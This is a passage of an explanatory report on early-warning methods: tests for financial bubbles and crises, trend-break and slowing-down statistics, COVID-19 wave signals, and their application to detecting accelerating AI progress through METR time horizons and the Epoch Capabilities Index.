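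For a warning system, whether the figure available at the time tends to precede crises seems to matter more than whether it matches a later estimate. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a BIS defence of the indicator, concedes that many criticisms have merit but finds the gap a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises. The revisions matter more if officials use the exact size of the gap to decide how much capital to require.

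### A test for explosive prices

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, look for growth that feeds on itself. They estimate the regression

Δy_t = α + βy_{t−1} + Σψ_iΔy_{t−i} + ε_t.

Here y is the ratio of share prices to dividends, Δy is its monthly change, α is a constant, the terms with ψ allow recent changes to carry over into the current one, and ε is random noise. If the coefficient β is zero, the next change does not depend on the current level and y wanders at random. If β is negative, y tends to return to its average. If β is positive, y rises faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive. With a β of 0.02, a rise above the starting level compounds at 2% a month and doubles in about three years. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error.

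A single regression on the whole record would miss most bubbles, because a price that soars and then collapses looks overall like one that returns to its average. Phillips and colleagues therefore repeat the regression over many windows:

1. They take one month as the end of the window and run the regression on every window of at least a minimum length that ends there. With 200 months of data and a minimum of 36, this means 165 regressions for the last month.
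2. They keep the largest of the test statistics.
3. They compare it with a critical value, which they get by applying the same procedure to simulated random series. This step is necessary because the largest of 165 statistics will often be high by chance.
4. They move on to the next month and start again.

The bubble's estimated start is the first month in which the statistic exceeds the critical value, and its estimated end is the first later month in which the statistic drops below that value. Very short episodes do not count. Each month's result uses only data up to that month, so a central bank could run the test as the figures arrive.

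The test picks out the well-known booms and crashes in the S&P 500 index of American shares since 1871. An earlier test, in which every window began at the same date, found far fewer in the same data, so the results depend heavily on the choice of windows. The newer test dates the start of the dot-com bubble to 1995, more than four years before the market peaked in March 2000, so its alarm did not mean that a crash was close.

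The estimated start also comes later than the true one, because the statistic crosses the threshold only after some months of explosive growth. The test does not distinguish bubbles from justified price rises. For example, shares in a new industry may become much more expensive because investors correctly expect large profits.

This test would classify ordinary exponential growth as explosive, because a quantity y that grows by a steady 5% a month has a β of 0.05. For share prices, dividing by dividends removes the growth that the two have in common. An analyst applying the test to AI could instead use the logarithm of computing power or revenue as y. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line with a β of zero, and β is positive only if the percentage growth rate rises with the level.

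### Curves that point to a crash date

The physicist Didier Sornette and several colleagues tried to estimate when a bubble would end. Their model, the log-periodic power law, is

y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β[1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)].

In this formula, y is a share index or its logarithm, and t_c is the critical date, by which the bubble should end. A is the value of y at that date. Both A and β have different meanings here than in the earlier equations. B is negative, which makes y rise as the critical date approaches, and a β between 0 and 1 makes the rise ever steeper. The cosine adds swings around the curve, with C setting their size, ω their frequency and φ their position. At t_c, y stays finite but its slope becomes infinite, so t_c has much the same role as T on the worked path for AI software.

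The swings get shorter as the critical date approaches, which gives a second clue to that date. With ω at its typical value of 6.36, each swing is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If one swing peaks 27 months before the critical date, the next three peak about 10, 3.7 and 1.4 months before it.

The theory behind the formula is that traders increasingly imitate one another as a bubble grows, which makes a crash more likely. Investors will hold shares despite that risk only if prices are rising fast enough to compensate them, so prices rise faster as a crash becomes more likely.

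Johansen and Sornette, in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, argue that this pattern preceded several crashes, including those of 1929 and 1987. They report that it almost never appeared in about 100,000 years of simulated trading. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, they extend the evidence to 20 major cases and describe tests on two decades of data from Hong Kong. For later work, Johansen proposed that β before a crash should be between 0.15 and 0.51, and ω between 4.8 and 7.9.

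Brée and Joseph checked these claims in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010). They identified 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008, defining a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a one-year high. The best-fitting curve had both parameters within the proposed ranges before seven of the 11. Only three of the crashes had not been used to set the ranges, and both parameters were within them before one of those three, in 2007. The critical date given by the model for that crash was the day the fall began.

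Even this success is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brée and Joseph fitted each curve to data that ended at the peak. A forecaster in October 2007 would not have known that the market had peaked. They also studied only bubbles that ended in a crash, so their results do not measure how often the model gives false alarms.

The estimated dates were unstable too. Three curves fitted the rise before the 1980 crash almost equally well, but their critical dates were 3, 26 and 52 days after the last data point. For the 2000 crash, the three dates were 9, 264 and 290 days after it. Within each set, the curves' average errors differed by less than 6%. With seven adjustable parameters, very different curves can fit the same data almost equally well.

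Brée and Joseph also found that 18 of 30 curves Sornette and Johansen had published sloped downwards at some point, although the theory requires the expected price to rise all the time. They mention two other researchers who imposed this requirement when fitting the model to American data from 1912 to 2000. The restricted model gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 periods that led to a crash within a year. In four of the eight Hong Kong cases, Sornette and Johansen had also moved the start of the bubble to a later date, apparently by judgement. Brée and Joseph still think the model might be worth developing into one that gives probabilities instead of a single date.

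### Crashes after steep price rises

Counting what happened after past booms requires far fewer assumptions. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) identifies 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the overall market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of them a crash followed, defined as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The table shows how the chance of a crash depends on the size of the rise. Its international figures cover 31 countries, mostly since the mid-1990s.

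| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Chance of a crash, US industries | Chance of a crash, international sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The 80% comes from only 15 cases, which are not independent. For example, four of the 40 American run-ups were part of the dot-com boom. But the pattern is similar in both samples, and past volatility explains only a small part of it.

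These results partly answer the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Fama was right about average returns, which were close to zero over the two years after a run-up. Some industries never crashed. Health-sector shares, for example, had doubled by April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. In industries that did crash, prices typically rose another 30% over about six months before the crash. But in nine of the 21 American cases the crash began within three months, and in Germany's dot-com boom prices peaked 23 months after the first alarm.

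An investor who sells short in the months before the crash can lose a great deal of money even if the warning is correct. Regulators don't need to time the crash so precisely. If they know that the chance of a crash has risen from 14% to 53%, they can ask whether banks could survive one, and it matters little whether the crash comes in three months or 23.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, young firms had outperformed old ones, or prices had risen abruptly. Sales growth did not help distinguish the two groups in the American data. These findings concern share prices, and AI companies' shares could crash whether or not AI progress speeds up.

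### When credit and prices rise together

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, get better results for banking crises by combining two ordinary measures, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They place a country in the "red zone" if credit growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of the sample and asset price growth is in the top third. They define the red zone separately for businesses, using share prices, and for households, using house prices. The table shows the chance of a crisis within three years for the business version.

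| Growth in business credit | Share price growth in the bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fifth | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Top fifth | 19% | 19% | 45% |

The risk of a financial crisis is about 7% in normal times. Rapid credit growth or rapid price growth alone raises it moderately, and the two together raise it to 45%. The corresponding figure for households is 37%. Credit growth looks like a much weaker predictor in a standard linear regression, where an increase of one standard deviation adds only 5.3 percentage points to the chance of a crisis. The regression averages over many harmless lending booms, which obscures the higher risk when credit and prices grow rapidly together.

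These crises were slow to arrive. A country in the business red zone had only a 13% chance of a crisis within a year, and a country in the household red zone had a 14% chance. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, which would have given officials five years of warning.

The indicator still missed many crises, as only 64% of them came within three years of a red zone of either kind. Some of the missed crises spread from abroad. In 2007, Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. When Greenwood and colleagues took those countries into account, they estimated Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and a crisis began there in 2008.

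The 45% figure is less certain than the large sample suggests, because it rests on about 75 country-years, many of which are consecutive years of one boom or come from booms that happened in several countries at once. The results were similar, though, when the thresholds used only information available at the time, and when the data stopped before the 2008 crisis. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that never acting on the red zone makes sense only if the cost of a false alarm, relative to that of a missed crisis, is implausibly high.

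### What makes an indicator usable

An official who has to act on an indicator needs more than statistical accuracy. Drehmann and Juselius add requirements for timing, stability and ease of interpretation.

The timing requirement rules out indicators that become reliable only when it is too late to respond. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) tested indicators at different lengths of time before a crisis instead of giving each a single score. The credit-to-GDP gap performed best well before a crisis. The debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, performed best closer to one. This makes sense because borrowers can take on debt for years before the payments become hard to meet. A regulator who needs a year or more to raise capital requirements would rely mainly on the gap and use the debt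 service ratio to judge how close a crisis is.

A stable indicator stays on once it has come on, and it does not become less reliable as the crisis approaches. Share prices are unstable indicators because they can start falling well before a banking crisis and recover several times before it begins. The three-month growth rate on the worked AI path could be unstable in the same way, and a longer window would make it steadier but add to the detection delay.

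Ease of interpretation matters because officials have to defend costly, unpopular decisions. A finance minister can explain that lending has grown much faster than the economy. It would be much harder to explain that a model with seven fitted parameters puts the critical date in the third week of October, and a sceptic could produce another fit that puts it in the following summer. For AI, "progress is twice as fast as in the baseline years" is much easier to explain than a composite score whose weights change every quarter, even if the composite is slightly more accurate.

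### From financial crises to an AI transition

Evidence from bubbles and financial crises supports measuring the build-up of vulnerability but gives little support for predicting exact dates. Anyone who fits the growth equation to AI data to estimate the date T will probably have the same trouble as users of the log-periodic model.

The AI counterpart of a credit boom would be a set of conditions that make rapid acceleration possible, such as AI systems doing a high share of research and having plenty of computing power to do it. An agency could track these conditions and report a range of probabilities without naming a month. But economists know what a credit boom implies only because they have watched dozens of them end, and nobody can yet say whether a given level of automation implies a 10% or a 60% chance of acceleration.

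Financial indicators also predict reversals, whereas in a backloaded transition the rise continues. After shares in an American industry had doubled, the chance that they would gain at least a further 40% above the return on safe government debt within two years was only 18%. If anything, the record of bubbles suggests that extreme growth often ends soon. It shows that people can recognise an unstable situation, but it is not evidence that AI progress would keep accelerating once it had started to.

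### When a warning prevents the event

Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and their creditors may react to a warning in ways that avert the crisis, so an indicator could stop working after its inventors publish it. Suppose an indicator gives 100 alarms, and 45 of them would be followed by crises if nobody responded. If officials respond each time and prevent two-thirds of those crises, only 15 occur. Now 85% of the alarms appear false, although the indicator is as accurate as before and has helped prevent 30 crises. An analyst who reset the threshold using this new record would probably weaken a working system.

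A bad reading may also cause a crisis that would not otherwise have occurred, if investors all watch the same indicator and withdraw their money in response. The indicator would then look more accurate than it was.

An agency can guard against the first problem by recording, with each alarm, what it expects to happen without a response and which figures should change first if the response works. For example, if officials restrict the computing power available for automated AI research, the measured pace of that research should slow within a few months. Economists can also compare countries that tightened their banking rules during a boom with countries that did not. A single worldwide AI transition might allow no such comparison, so the agency's recorded forecast could be the only evidence of what the response achieved.

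## Testing whether growth is speeding up

The example path for AI software is a smooth curve, so its growth rate is easy to read. Real readings scatter around the trend, so an analyst has to decide whether a few high ones mean growth is speeding up. The explosive-price test from economics can help, but it needs years of readings. Simpler methods can work with less data, though even they take months to confirm a change.

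### Plotting the doubling time

On an ordinary chart, exponential and superexponential growth both look like a curve that bends upwards. A plot of the doubling time separates them. The procedure works for any series of positive numbers with a true zero, such as revenue, computing power or infections:

1. Take the natural logarithm of every reading. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.
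2. Fit a straight line to each run of consecutive readings, such as every six-month window. The slope estimates the growth rate in the middle of that window.
3. Divide 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by each slope to get the doubling time, and plot it against the window's middle date.

The table applies this test to three series without noise, using one window per quarter. All three start at 1 and grow by 55% in the first three months. The logistic series has a ceiling of 20, and the superexponential series is the path from the worked example.

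| Quarter ending in month | Exponential: level | Doubling time, months | Logistic: level | Doubling time, months | Superexponential: level | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2.41 | 4.7 | 2.38 | 4.9 | 2.65 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 3.75 | 4.7 | 3.56 | 5.2 | 5.19 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 5.83 | 4.7 | 5.14 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 9.06 | 4.7 | 7.14 | 6.4 | 54.4 | 1.4 |

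The doubling time stays flat for exponential growth and rises ever more steeply for the logistic curve. On the worked path it falls by about 0.8 months every quarter. This straight line follows from the growth equation, in which the growth rate g equals cA^e. Since A grows at the rate g, A^e grows at the rate eg, and therefore

dg/dt = eg², which gives d(1/g)/dt = −e.

The doubling time is 0.693/g, so it changes by −0.693e months per month. With e at 0.39, it falls by 0.27 months each month and reaches zero at T, in month 19. An analyst can also estimate e from the slope of the plot.

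However, a doubling time can keep falling without ever reaching zero. Ord describes growth in which dA/dt is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, which could happen if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. The doubling time then shrinks by the same percentage in every period. If it started with the same two values as the worked path, 4.7 and 3.9 months, the next three would be 3.2, 2.7 and 2.2 months instead of 3.1, 2.3 and 1.4. With noisy data, nobody could tell the two paths apart before about month 12. The plot can therefore show acceleration long before it can support a date for T.

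Noise affects doubling times badly because they are inversely proportional to growth rates. Suppose each reading is typically too high or too low by 0.3 on the natural logarithmic scale, which means about 35% too high or 26% too low. A growth rate calculated from two readings three months apart then has a standard error of 0.14 a month. If the estimated growth rate is 0.154 a month, one standard error either way gives doubling times from 2.3 months to about 55 months. An analyst should calculate the range for the growth rate first, then convert its two ends to doubling times.

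Many AI indexes lack the required true zero. Suppose every ten points on an index stand for a doubling of some underlying ability. If the index rises from 100 to 110 to 120 at equal intervals, the ability is growing exponentially, but the index's doubling time lengthens, which wrongly suggests that progress is slowing. For such an index, the analyst should look for a bend in the score itself rather than in its logarithm.

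### Regression with a breakpoint

To test for a bend, an analyst can fit a line that is allowed to change slope once:

ln A = a + gt + h × max(0, t − B) + noise.

Here a is the starting level, g is the growth rate before the break, and B is the date of the break, or breakpoint. The term with h is zero until B and then adds h to the growth rate. If the analyst fixed B before seeing the data, they can simply check whether the estimate of h is more than two standard errors above zero. When growth is steady, this happens by chance only about 2% of the time.

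People usually notice a bend in a chart and then test for a break at that date. This makes false alarms much more likely, because noise nearly always produces a bend somewhere. If an analyst tried ten candidate dates and the results were independent, at least one would pass the test by chance about 21% of the time. Results for neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 2% for a single date. Choosing among several measures of progress makes false alarms more likely still.

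Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for a break at an unknown date among three major advances of the preceding fifteen years. Like the explosive-price test, these tests calculate many statistics, one for each candidate date, and keep the largest, with a higher threshold to allow for that choice. The higher threshold controls false alarms but delays confirmation. Standard versions also ignore candidate dates near the ends of the record, often the first and last 15%, because a line fitted there would rest on too few readings. With three years of monthly data, a 15% cutoff prevents the test from finding a break in the last five months, the most important period for a warning system.

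An agency can avoid some of this by naming candidate dates in advance, such as the month when a company first gives its researchers a new AI system. It can also treat a bend in one series as a hypothesis and test it on later readings or on a different series.

A significant test result can come from a growth rate that drifts upwards as well as from one that changed in a single step. These two patterns imply very different futures, so the distinction matters for the breaks that analysts have found in AI indexes. Shocks that never fade can also produce a convincing bend without any change in the underlying growth rate.

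### Comparing models

Another approach is to fit several curves to the same data, such as a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a logistic curve and the growth equation. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so analysts usually penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood),

where k is the number of parameters and the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lowest AIC wins.

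Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, argue that comparing models by AIC is not enough for a warning system, because the AIC doesn't show how often it will raise a false alarm or miss a real change. They studied populations and climates near collapse, but their alternative should work for growth too. An analyst would fit both the steady and the accelerating model to the data, simulate 500 series from each, and refit both models to every simulated series. The difference in fit will tend to be larger in the series that accelerate. The overlap between the two sets of results shows how many false alarms the analyst must accept to catch a given share of accelerations.

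In all three datasets that Boettiger and Hastings examined, the model of an approaching collapse had a better AIC score. But in one of them, a rule that detected 90% of simulated collapses also gave a false alarm in 55% of the simulated stable series. Before collecting any data, an agency could run the same kind of simulation to find out how many months of readings it would need.

### How long confirmation takes

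A simple formula gives a rough detection delay. Suppose the growth rate jumps to a new value, and the analyst fits a line to the logarithms of the n readings taken over the L months since the jump. If s is the typical error of a reading on the logarithmic scale, the standard error of the slope is about

s√12 / (L√n).

This formula treats the old growth rate as known. That is reasonable after two years of monthly readings, which would give the old rate to within about 0.01 a month.

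If s = 0.3 and the growth rate doubles from 0.154 a month (a doubling time of 4.5 months) to 0.308, the increase equals two standard errors after 5.7 months with monthly readings and after 8.2 months with quarterly readings. Counting whole readings gives nearly the same answer. The analyst needs six monthly readings, which take five to six months, or three quarterly readings, which take six to nine months, depending on how soon after the increase the first reading falls.

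At that point, however, the chance of detection is only 50%, because the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the true slope as above it. For a 90% chance, the increase must be about 3.3 standard errors. The table gives the delay in months for different amounts of noise.

| Typical error s | Monthly data: 50% chance | Monthly data: 90% chance | Quarterly data: 50% chance | Quarterly data: 90% chance |
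|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 16.0 |

Improving the measurements helps more than taking them more often. Halving the noise shortens the delay by 37%, while doubling the number of readings shortens it by only 21%. Extra readings help even less if errors are correlated from one reading to the next, for instance because one flawed test affects several months in a row. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) lists this autocorrelation among the factors that determine how soon a trend becomes detectable. If the errors in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises by a factor of about 1.7, and the delay grows from 5.7 months to about eight.

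Gradual acceleration takes longer to confirm than a jump because it adds little growth at first. On the worked path, the growth rate starts at 0.135 a month, averages 0.154 over the first doubling, and is only 19% above its starting value after three months. If the rate instead doubled suddenly from 0.135, the change would have an even chance of being confirmed after 6.2 months. On the worked path, the slope of a line fitted to all the monthly readings since the start takes about 10.7 months to exceed the old rate by two standard errors.

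By then the true pace is 2.3 times its starting value, and 6.4 months remain before it reaches ten times that value. The earlier response schedule assumed detection at almost the same date, but without noise. An agency would have to wait until about month 12.5 for a 90% chance of detection. It could accept a weaker signal instead, but it would then get more false alarms.

### Critical slowing down

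Some systems may show warning signs before their trend changes. Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out this idea in a 2009 review in *Nature*, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) includes a version of it. The review concerns tipping points, at which a small change in conditions sends a system into a very different state. For example, a clear lake that absorbs more and more fertiliser can suddenly turn murky.

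A stable system behaves like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. As the system approaches a tipping point, the bowl gets shallower and the ball rolls back more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. Each new push arrives before the effect of the last one has faded, so the ball moves further from the bottom (higher variance) and each position is more like the previous one (higher autocorrelation).

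If a small deviation shrinks at a rate of k per month, it halves in 0.693/k months, and its variance under random shocks is proportional to 1/k. When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the halving time rises from 0.7 to 6.9 months, the correlation between one month and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance increases tenfold, even though the average state of the system may barely have moved.

Dakos found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments with yeast, cyanobacteria and a whole lake that also produced the expected signs, but researchers already had good reason to expect the right kind of tipping point in those experiments. In other systems, variance falls or stays the same before a collapse, and slowing down can also occur when no tipping point is near. Boettiger and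 colleagues conclude that researchers must establish the mechanism before they can use slowing down as a warning.

### Tests on COVID-19

Epidemics have a tipping point where the reproduction number passes 1. Below 1, each imported case starts a chain of infections that dies out, but the chains get longer as the number approaches 1. Counting itself, an imported case leads to an average of two cases when the reproduction number is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

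In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) looked for slowing down before second waves in ten countries and regions in 2020. They scored each indicator by how often it ranked a period around the start of a wave above a quiet period, so guessing would score 0.5. In the six places that best matched the theory, where the reproduction number rose slowly and the noise was fairly regular, variance scored 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how the researchers removed the trend. Autocorrelation scored close to 0.5. In the other four places, variance scored 0.20 or 0.09 because it tended to fall when it should have risen.

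Even the good scores combine advance warning with detection after a wave had started, because Proverbio and colleagues included readings up to five days after each wave began. The longest advance warning was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000 people.

O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) into one indicator. In the United Kingdom, it missed the first wave, gave a warning 48 days before the second and was ten days late for the third. The theory would not predict a warning before the first wave, because the virus arrived with a reproduction number already well above 1. Across the countries studied, indicators missed 62% of first waves on average but only 27% of second waves. The warnings were often brief,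 though, and a brief signal 48 days before a wave is hard to distinguish from a false alarm that a wave happened to follow.

*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about second waves in Europe. Most indicators fell before the second wave, apparently because infections had not settled after the first. O'Brien and Clements had restarted their calculation after each wave, which may explain part of the difference. A systematic review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, also found contrasting results. It notes that the only study to anticipate the first wave, which it did in seven of nine countries, did not report how early its warnings came or how many were false. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, are more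 hopeful and see increasing evidence that such signals can improve responses to rises and falls in cases.

Boettiger and Hastings found that early warning indicators have severe limits even when the theory holds. They fitted a stable model and a model approaching a tipping point to data from a simulated population under growing environmental stress, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and Antarctic ice cores from before a glaciation. They then simulated series from the fitted models and used them to test two indicators, a rising trend in variance and a comparison of how well the two models fitted.

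| Dataset | Readings | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Model comparison | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

In two of the three cases, variance was about as useful as guessing. Model comparison usually did much better, but this test favoured it because one of the two models was always the true one. Even so, model comparison had high error rates with only 16 or 40 readings, and most measures of AI progress have about that few.

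### Why accelerating growth may show no slowing down

Critical slowing down requires a stable state to which the system returns after a shock, and growth that feeds on itself has no such state. Suppose a lucky discovery puts AI software 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It stays 1% ahead if growth is exponential, but if e is above zero, the lead grows at the rate eg, the same rate at which g grows. The lead is therefore 2% when the pace has doubled and 10% when the pace has increased tenfold. The system does not recover from shocks at any point on the worked path, so there is no recovery that could slow down.

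The variance might still increase as random leads and setbacks grow, but they grow only as fast as the pace multiplier, so variance would give no earlier warning than the growth rate. Measurement errors would probably hide the increase anyway.

O'Brien and Clements point to simulations in which warning signals also rose early in exponential and logistic growth. Variance can rise just because larger numbers fluctuate more. They used raw daily case counts without removing the trend, so some of their signals may have reflected only early growth. Detecting that growth can still be a useful warning, but estimating the growth rate directly would be simpler.

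Slowing down could in principle occur if the exponent e rose gradually from below zero to above it. When e is below zero, a lead of 1% shrinks over time, and it shrinks more slowly as e approaches zero. But the lead would shrink far too slowly for this to serve as a warning. At a growth rate of 0.135 a month, a lead takes about 13 months to halve if e is −0.39 and about 51 months if e is −0.1, so an agency would need many years of accurate data to notice the change.

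### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

People who know what drives a process can sometimes predict a change before it appears in the trend. Boettiger and colleagues give an early example from 1978, when ecologists used their knowledge of insects, birds and trees to build a model that showed sudden shifts were possible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers knew that new variants drove many of the waves, so they could look for warnings in the virus's genetic sequences. In *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves*, such signals came 6 to 20 days before three waves driven mainly by new variants. For two waves that probably came from existing variants, one signal was a day late and the other nine days early. These were the earliest correct signals from many possible settings, so an agency working in real time should expect less warning.

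For AI, the mechanism is feedback in which better software adds research labour, which then improves the software further. If an agency trusted the growth equation and its estimated exponent, it could raise the alarm when AI systems came close to automating all AI research. On the worked path, that alarm would come about 11 months earlier than one based on a test of the growth rate.

But the alarm would then depend on the accuracy of the estimate. Chan and colleagues also express the balance between research labour and the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a ratio, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 whenever e is above zero. The central estimates for the three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the rate at which ideas become harder to find stays at 1.01, a ratio of 1.9 leads to a tenfold pace in about 9 months, and a ratio of 1.2 in about 31 months. The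 90% ranges are wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which no explosion would occur. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, or too low because most of them leave out improvements after a model's initial training.

A model can also help curve-fitting detect a change sooner. If analysts can use the model to predict when the change should begin, and they know the level of the series at that date, they can fit the new line through that point. This halves the standard error of the slope and cuts the 5.7-month delay to about 3.6 months. But if growth changed a few months earlier or later than they assumed, the fitted line will have the wrong slope.

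## Tracking what AI systems can do

Analysts need several years of data to test whether AI progress is accelerating, and two public series provide it. METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Both have risen faster since 2024, though estimates of how much faster vary widely.

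### How METR builds the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the steps:

1. METR designs software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead.
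3. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times. METR ignores how long the system takes.
4. METR fits a curve that links the system's chance of success, p, to the human time, t.

The curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α reflects the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls off with each doubling of task length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

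*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a curve with a slope (β) of about 0.56, on which GPT-5 would complete 94% of five-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do everything a person can do in two hours, or that it works for two hours.

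METR's tasks range from questions that take a few seconds to a robot-control problem that takes about 30 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In January METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Such changes also change earlier results. Lee puts GPT-5's time horizon at three hours.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

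Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares models on a single scale, even if they took different tests. It relies on item-response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams. In the version that Epoch AI spells out for a related mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three from the full table of results. It can compare two models that never took the same test by using results from other models that took both tests.

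The made-up example below sets a to 1. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and the hard test a difficulty of 4.

| Model | Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

C scores only four percentage points higher than B on the easy test, but the scale puts C as far above B as B is above A. The ECI's units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other scores are placed relative to those two.

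### How much progress has sped up

The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first. Estimates of the later doubling time range from about three to five months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Epoch AI dates a 40% speedup to October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

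METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (presumably at 50% success). Relative to a seven-month baseline, the pace multiplier is 1.9.

The estimated doubling times fall from 6.9 to 6.1, 4.4 and then 3.6 months, as the growth equation predicts. But different people calculated them from different versions of the task set, so they are much weaker evidence of a steady fall than four estimates made in the same way would be.

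The best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The record was 132 in May 2024 and 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 15 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174, a rise of 20 points in a year. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the new record as above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. The increase from 15 to 20 points a year may not be real, because Epoch AI changed its statistical method a week before the new record (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

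The most careful public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures and compared how well each curve predicted later data, mainly over the following six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

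That looks like a single step up in the rate of progress. But on individual measures, several curves that keep accelerating fit about as well, so we can't tell from the data up to April 2026 whether the rate will rise again. The fourth measure, based on an unusual machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break.

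### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic scale shows whether its doubling time is constant. The ECI has no such natural scale, so the table pairs Epoch AI's scores with the horizons Lee gives to check how ECI points convert into task length.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | Points per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
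| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes | 2.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 3.6 |

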